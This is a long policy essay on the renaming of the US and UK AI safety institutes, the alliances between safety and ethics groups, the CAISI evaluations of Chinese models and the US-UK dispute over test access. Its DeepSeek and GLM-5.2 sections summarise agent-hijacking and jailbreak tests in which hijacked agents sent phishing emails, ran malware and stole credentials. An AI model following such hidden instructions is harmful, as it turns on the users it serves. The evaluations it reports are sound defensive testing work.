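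The margin exaggerates the campaigners' strength. Cruz voted for removal after his compromise collapsed, so the 99 votes don't show that 99 senators had been persuaded. But the ban's opponents were a varied group that included Republican state officials, child safety groups, labour unions and right-wing populists. In his July 2026 essay *The Flood*, Leicht calls the alliance "almost impossibly broad". It included people who would have fitted in at the 2016 Democratic convention and others who would have fitted in on the editorial board of Breitbart News.

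Safety advocates joined the opposition. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit founded that June to warn the public about advanced AI, opposed the ban and later Trump's December 2025 executive order, which tried to curb state AI laws, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alliance for Secure AI*.

Ethics groups also organised separately. In July 2025, more than 90 labour, civil rights, environmental and consumer groups launched a "People's AI Action Plan" in response to Trump's, ConsumerAffairs reported. The members listed by the AI Now Institute include the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and Alexandra Reeve Givens's Center for Democracy & Technology. The groups complained that the administration was giving too much to big technology companies. Safety advocates could agree with much of this, but the campaign was not about catastrophic risks.

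### What the partners would not trade

The alliance faced a harder question in June 2026, when Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released their framework for frontier models as a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft offered safety advocates a lot. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. What they publish would have to cover the danger that a model used inside the company evades oversight. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the largest developers would also face audits twice a year.

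The trade-off was the three-year override of state laws, which covered only laws on the development of AI models, so states could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Roll Call noted, however, that the text did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

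Safety groups opposed the draft. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The group began running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state before she released the text. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it, partly because state laws did more for child safety and consumers. Unions and consumer advocates also objected. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, though three of their colleagues had helped release it.

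Leicht, who admits to liking the draft, thinks its safety gains were real and that the advocates' response shows how the alliance hurts them. The advertisements against Trahan left out the safety provisions. They linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht argues that safety groups risked behaving like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat" because they had committed themselves to partners who would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow rules on frontier models.

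This convincingly explains why a broad alliance blocks laws more easily than it passes them. A union, a child safety group and a person worried about rogue AI can all want to keep state laws, each with a different law in mind. To pass a federal bill, they would have to agree on which state laws to give up, and the union has no reason to give up a workplace rule to get audits at OpenAI.

It is less clear that safety advocates made a mistake. They may have thought the draft was a bad bargain because Congress might weaken the federal rules later. Leicht concedes that the draft would probably have failed anyway, and that its opponents were betting that they would get better offers as voters grew more worried.

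That bet partly succeeded. Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It kept the independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. But its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a "patchwork" of state regulations (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*), so the dispute over preemption continued. By mid-September, the advocates had kept the state laws but were still waiting for a federal one. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

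The draft would also have strengthened and funded the US center. In 2025 Carson had welcomed the center's survival, but a year later his group campaigned against a bill that would have made it permanent. Safety advocates lost that chance because they valued state laws more and rejected the bill, not because offended ethics groups had deserted the center.

### In court together

Safety advocates and groups closer to the ethics side have also cooperated in the courts. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) organised a brief defending the public's right to know what goes into AI training data, against objections from the developer xAI. The safety groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project signed it, along with Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long warned about loss of control over AI. The Electronic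 Privacy Information Center and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which focus mainly on privacy and surveillance, also signed.

The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy signed this brief and also belongs to the coalition behind the People's AI Action Plan. This overlap shows that a group could work with both sides, though not that the two sides had merged. The Alliance for Secure AI formed only in June 2025, the month the US institute was renamed, so the groups can't have signed together before the renaming.

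The lawsuit of 12 November 2026 went much further. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The Associated Press describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer groups (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They say in their complaint that no other industry may treat unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they sued under California's unfair competition law, and the practices they call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

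A court may well reject such a sweeping request, but the suit still matters to the coalition argument because Public Citizen, which also campaigns on drug prices, trade and money in politics, has taken up the central fear of safety advocates. The group didn't need the language of either institute's old remit to do so. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) accuses the companies of building systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks", which is close to the governments' own list of security threats.

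The suit doesn't refute Leicht, however, because plaintiffs who ask a judge to stop everything don't have to decide which aims to give up. If a company offered to settle by accepting outside tests for bioweapons but offered nothing on children's safety, the four groups might find it much harder to agree.

### Safety groups that call themselves "secure"

Some safety advocates have adopted the governments' new vocabulary. Both the Alliance for Secure AI and the Secure AI Project have "secure" in their names, and the Alliance's first advertising campaign gave different messages to different political audiences. This approach resembles that of Leicht's Paulus, the safety advocate who hopes to be better received under a new title. The Alliance later joined Public Citizen, a group on the left, in suing the leading developers, and there is no sign that its partners objected to the word "secure".

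Leicht recommends more variety of this kind, with many separate safety organisations, so that a security hawk, a free-market moderate and a left-wing populist could each find one to work with. If only a few organisations work on safety, opponents can attack them as a bloc. In 2026, rival political funds spent heavily on a New York congressional primary, one to elect the safety advocate Alex Bores and the other to stop him, and Bores lost. By contrast, a hawkish official such as Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, would be hard to mistake for an effective altruist, a member of the charitable movement that has funded much AI safety work.

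Safety advocates who look for allies in national security can find people who take AI's dangers seriously but don't want the public to read about them. Cairncross, who helped stop the US center's reports, is one example. Unions and child safety groups at least have no interest in keeping those dangers secret.

### Advocates who would rather campaign alone

Other safety advocates distrust broad alliances in general. They think that only drastic measures would help much, such as an international pause negotiated with China or tight limits on private ownership of AI chips. Politicians won't consider these unless they understand that companies are trying to build machines more capable than any person, and that nobody knows how to control such machines reliably. Even a coalition that wins can make this harder to explain if it talks mostly about deepfakes and jobs.

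The usual reply is that the same few companies are responsible for both kinds of harm, so people who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone can still agree to restrain those companies. This works well for a general demand to slow down, and the November lawsuit follows the same logic. But it works poorly for narrower policies, which may address only one group's concerns. A ban on automated hiring would please many ethics groups but wouldn't reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and a secure facility for testing models on bioweapons would do nothing about hiring.

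These advocates might be slightly relieved that an institute without bias work has fewer subjects to explain. But they have little reason to welcome the word "security", which is likely to make politicians think of hackers and China before an AI system nobody can control.

The midterm elections of November 2026 strengthened the case for the broad alliance. Democrats won back control of Congress, and Swenson reports that they were stressing the need to regulate AI. The best argument for the alliance, which Leicht took seriously in July, was that Democrats would drive technology regulation and could not pass it if labour and child safety groups opposed it. Support from those groups now matters more, and Republican goodwill, which the security label was supposed to protect, matters somewhat less, though a bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could veto it.

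### An alliance with other priorities

Apart from the draft of June 2026, the joint campaigns left the US center alone.

| Campaign | What the groups wanted | Who took part | Consequence for the US center |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-law ban, summer 2025 | To let states keep their AI laws | Safety and child safety groups, unions, populists | None |
| Court brief on training data | Disclosure by developers | Safety, privacy and child safety groups | None |
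| Trahan-Obernolte draft, June 2026 | No preemption | Safety groups, unions, consumer advocates | They opposed a bill that would have made it permanent |
| Lawsuit, November 2026 | A halt to new frontier models | A safety group with consumer and child safety groups | None |

Safety advocates and ethics groups had little alliance for the renamings to break. Their research had been largely separate for years. The political alliance that does exist formed around state laws and anger at technology companies, and it was most effective within a month of the American renaming. Consumer, child safety and labour groups are at its centre. Groups that work mainly on discrimination are harder to find in it, so the old division may persist within this much broader alliance.

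The coalition argument is still partly persuasive when applied to the institutes themselves. In February 2025, Givens gave reasons why an ethics group should want the US institute funded, but the joint campaigns since then have been about other things. When the White House told the center to stop publishing, the best-documented protest came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator. If ethics groups had once been ready to defend the institutes, they had reason to do so then, because they shared safety advocates' interest in publication. But we don't know that they would have done more to defend an institute that still had bias in its remit.

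All of these campaigns were American. Ethics groups in Britain had a much clearer grievance, because the government explicitly excluded bias from its institute's work, but the institute has not yet needed their help because it has had the prime minister's support. Their willingness to defend it would be tested if a later government wanted to cut its budget and safety advocates had to ask the Ada Lovelace Institute for help.

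## Cases in which security work followed national rivalry

Domestic campaigners have little say when governments disagree over who may test a model. If the rivalry argument is right, a security remit does the most harm in these disputes. Relevant evidence includes the US center's reports on Chinese models, an American attempt to make British testers wait their turn, and the history of the institutes' international network.

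### DeepSeek as "adversary AI"

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The center began with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The center used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies.

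The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

The gap was wider in the security tests. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

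The center also asked the models politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Other parts of the evaluation had little to do with danger. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. The center also counted downloads of DeepSeek's models, which had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. A model's price doesn't show whether it could help a terrorist, but it can help a commerce secretary who wants customers to buy American. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

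### How fair was the test?

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford makes "uncensored" models and so has a stake in the matter, but several of the criticisms are specific enough to check.

Lutnick had told the center to look for backdoors in foreign models, and Hartford points out that it reported none in DeepSeek's. Hartford also correctly distinguishes between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and running the downloaded model on one's own computer, which doesn't send data anywhere. The distinction is useful to anyone deciding whether to use the model, but Lutnick's remark about foreign AI in general ignored it.

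Hartford's complaint that the center compared DeepSeek with no other open models is partly wrong, because the comparison included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open. Including models from Meta or Mistral would still have helped to show whether the weak safeguards were specific to Chinese models or common to open models. Hartford attributes DeepSeek's weak resistance to jailbreaks to a smaller budget for safety training. That may be so, but companies that use the model face the same risks whatever the cause, such as an email agent sending phishing messages.

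Hartford also objects to the private benchmarks, which outsiders can't rerun. The center's later work suggests it wanted them because developers can't easily tune a model to a test they haven't seen. In CAISI (2026), an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model looked about as capable as American models two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. On the center's own set, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

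The center calculated the eight-month gap using a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The center fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and put them on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times the odds of solving any given task.

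Outside estimates of the gap vary. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Both estimates compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but many of the best open models are Chinese. The center's figure therefore looks ordinary for an evaluator that relies on private tests, and there is no need to suspect that the center rigged the comparison.

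The center has also published results unfavorable to American companies. By May 2026 the price comparison had reversed, with DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Rivalry seems to have influenced which models the center examined and what it asked about them, but there is little sign that rivalry affected the scores.

### Political bias comes back

Hartford's best criticism is that the center did not test American models for American bias. Measuring how often a model repeats a government's narratives is a study of political bias, which officials had supposedly removed from the institutes' work. In March 2025 NIST deleted "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted in outside researchers. Six months later the center was publishing statistics on how often models repeated Beijing's narratives.

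The center refined the measure in its next evaluation, of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Staff asked questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic and calculated the average percentage of Communist Party talking points that each model's answers agreed with. CAISI found that Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% in Chinese, only 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testing the model only in English would therefore have missed most of the censorship.

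Independent researchers have found the same kind of censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving the China claims. Compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points for ten of the 19 models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests involving the China claims than the harmless ones.

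*InfoOps Bench* also found that part of DeepSeek's apparent caution about political manipulation was censorship, which a tester who looked only at refusals could have mistaken for good safety training. Testers therefore have a sound technical reason to measure state narratives, apart from any wish to embarrass China.

But the result depends on which version of a model people use. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 answered differently from the comparison models, but a version hosted by Amazon did not. The researchers add that most of the comparison models were Western and that a different set could have produced different results. Any test of bias needs some idea of a normal answer, and American officials had complained about this when the bias concerned race or sex.

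The center could easily adapt its method to domestic politics by counting how often a model repeats the talking points of the White House or of either American party, in several languages, and publishing the figures for every large developer. For ethics groups, this would still be a poor substitute for what the British institute promised in 2023, because it would not show whether a model treats black and white loan applicants differently.

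The center did not keep up even the narrower work. Its published evaluations after Kimi K2 contain no measure of state narratives.

| Chinese model | Published | Capability | Safeguards and security | State narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (two versions) and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Far weaker than US models | Four times as many as US models |
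| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Behind GPT-5 in hacking and software, ahead on one maths test | Not covered | About 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | Not covered | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Probably the best open model when released | Mixed | Not covered |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | July 2026 | Well behind the best US models in hacking | Did not prevent attempts at hacking | Not covered |

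### Whose faults the public can read about

The July reports are closer to what safety advocates wanted from a testing institute. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined whether the model would help with hacking or biology and how well it resisted hijacking. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded. An automated system that tailored attacks to the model had more success, though GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open models.

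GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But when the staff gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The biology test measured willingness and detail, not accuracy, so a model that confidently gave detailed but wrong answers would look dangerous.

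The center notes that users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however good the safeguards are. The developer can't withdraw the model once users have it. People who worry about catastrophic misuse would want a government to test such models whichever country they came from.

In June, officials told the center to pause its public reports while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The GLM-5.2 report is nonetheless dated 8 July, and NIST posted the Kimi K3 results on its own website on 23 July. Both exceptions to the pause were about Chinese models. They also qualify the Associated Press's report that the center had not resumed publication by November.

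By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, but its five detailed reports are all about Chinese models. It seems to have published no equivalent report on the safeguards of an American model since it was renamed. This imbalance is the strongest evidence for the rivalry argument in any of these cases. However, a security remit does not by itself produce it, since the AI Security Institute has published worrying results about American models and named them.

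The reports on Chinese models also include results for American models, which the center uses for comparison. On a test of building attacks against the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. The center tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer couldn't have got the same help from them. Still, readers who go past the summary can see that the models most capable of attack were American.

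### Testing together in July

The American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, jointly tested Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let people download it by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the release and four days before the download deadline.

The testers gave each model a simulated company network of about 20 computers and told it to carry out a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders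 and was deliberately built with a way in.

Kimi K3 didn't gain full control of the target in any of the 41 browser tasks, while the best American models did in about 20. The assessment reports these results in calm language and doesn't describe the model as an adversary's.

Two governments pooled their tests and warned the public before an open model became impossible to recall. This counts against the claim that security bodies won't cooperate. But it was an easy case, because the two countries are close allies and the model came from a shared rival. Sharing an American company's best model was harder.

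### Seventeen days in the autumn

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross runs. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model to the institute within a month.

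The White House's stated reason was defensive. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This reason has some merit, because a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software is useful to whoever has it first, and a few weeks' head start gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses it finds.

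But a senior official also told Politico that the policy applied "because they're American companies" and had covered every new frontier model. In July the two institutes had published joint results that included American models with safeguards switched off. Even if the US government had always insisted on going first, it had evidently let the British follow fairly closely until September.

Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to others, including international partners, "as quickly as possible". Both Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on governments that same month to "pace the frontier". Although he wanted governments to do more about AI, Anthropic did not share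 the model with a foreign government against Washington's wishes.

The British government wanted access for much the same reason the American government delayed it. Both wanted time to protect their own computers, but only the American government could tell the companies what to do. Narayan, the British AI minister, said he wanted Britain to be among the hardest countries to attack with AI. Two British pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in government systems, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

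On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Narayan had lobbied privately for the change and that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan partly credited a summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the reversal as a sign of a softer American line on international safety work. Two days before the reversal, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents.

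Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. It actually lasted longer, at least for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had withheld that model before the news came out. The institute did regain access in practice, since it later tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release.

The quick reversal is evidence of both strength and weakness in voluntary access. Access survived a direct request from the White House, which suggests that the arrangement did not depend entirely on the companies' goodwill. But it returned because a minister persuaded the American government, and the institute, which had no legal powers, could do little except wait. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

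A British law making testing a condition of selling a model there might help less than it seems. It would give companies a reason to argue Britain's case in Washington, but it couldn't protect them from American export controls like the ones Anthropic had faced that summer. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might delay selling the model in Britain. Meanwhile, British testers would know less about a model that criminals could use through stolen American accounts.

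Safety advocates' loss was temporary, but it affected the UK institute's most valuable asset. A badly timed gap in its tests could have hidden a further weakening of the methods for monitoring AI agents.

### The declaration in Paris

The American and British governments had shown some reluctance about international agreements before either institute changed its name. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. British officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

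Both renamings came after the refusal, Kyle's by only three days, so they can't have caused it. More plausibly, both the refusal and the new names came from seeing AI as a matter of national strength. A wish to stay close to Trump may also have influenced Britain.

Safety advocates may not have lost much in Paris. The declaration contained little about catastrophic risk, and many of them were disappointed with the summit before anyone refused to sign. Someone worried about bioweapons could share the British complaint that the declaration neglected hard questions about security. The refusal was a worse sign for people who hoped that China and the United States would at least sign the same general statements, as they had at Bletchley Park in 2023.

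### A network without "safety"

The institutes' own network is a better test, because its members do technical work and don't have to agree on much politically. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. Biden was still president and the American and British institutes still had "safety" in their names, so the security reframing did not cause China's exclusion.

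In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The reframing probably caused this change, since two of the network's most important members were no longer called safety institutes. The members did not replace "safety" with "security". A technical name suits a group whose governments disagree about regulation, and it was likely the easiest way to keep the United States in.

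Members of the network kept working together, and in July 2025, a month after Lutnick's announcement, they published a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Under its new name, the network has published a list of key practices and open questions for measurement, which NIST announced on its website. Without shared methods, a result from Tokyo can't be compared with one from London. However, none of this work required companies to hand over their best models to every member, and it created no obligations for anyone.

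### Contact with China

Evidence of cooperation with China on safety in 2026 is thin. In July, *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited a Reuters report that the US and China planned to hold talks on AI in September. The plan gives little indication of what officials would discuss, and the rest of the article concerned a threat from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had said that the administration would investigate whether Chinese companies had built their models by copying the outputs of American ones, and might impose sanctions on them.

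Britain may create the next opening for cooperation with China, which is a member of the G20, where Burnham plans to seek an agreement on AI safety in 2027. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that the UK institute could act as an impartial mediator because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They suggest that it work on verification (ways to check what AI developers and agents are doing), which any serious agreement between Washington and Beijing would need.

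The events of September weaken the case for Britain as a broker. Chinese officials may reasonably doubt the independence of an institute that needs the White House's permission to see American models and recently helped the American center test a Chinese model. They might still accept its methods if it published enough for Chinese engineers to check them, which would be harder for a body that treats its results as secret.

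### Would it have happened anyway?

Defenders of the reframing can reply that security work doesn't rule out cooperation. American and British intelligence agencies have shared intercepted messages since the Second World War, and the United States negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union while preparing to fight it. Officials who think of AI as dangerous may even recognize the value of an agreement sooner than those who think of it as an export.

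The reply works well for allies, as in the July test and the restored access. So far it works less well for rivals, because arms control negotiators had instructions to reach a deal and neither institute has such instructions. Some secrecy also makes sense to safety advocates. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. A stolen model might end up with people who remove every safeguard, which is a reason to be careful about who gets access.

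Rivalry would also have been fierce without the renamings. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a year before the US institute existed. Congress has pursued the subject independently too. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners compared Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked, and then cost billions of dollars to remove. They recommended building an American alternative and tracking which Chinese models people use, and warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. If the center had closed in 2025, politicians with these worries would probably have asked another agency to test DeepSeek.

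The White House would very likely have made its September request even if the institutes had not been recast as security bodies. The request came from the national cyber director, not the center, and concerned access to American companies' products. A British institute with "safety" still in its name would have been just as foreign. It might have had slightly more trouble arguing that it needed the models to protect a country from attack, but Narayan's success owed more to lobbying than to the institute's name.

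The reframing directly affected the center's public reports. Lutnick made comparison with adversaries one of the center's duties, and under the Action Plan it was to publish on Chinese models, with no matching instruction about American ones. The name mattered little, since the same administration could have given the old institute those orders, but the orders made the public record lopsided. They would be fairly easy to change, because the center already runs the same tests on American models and includes many of the scores in its reports on Chinese ones.
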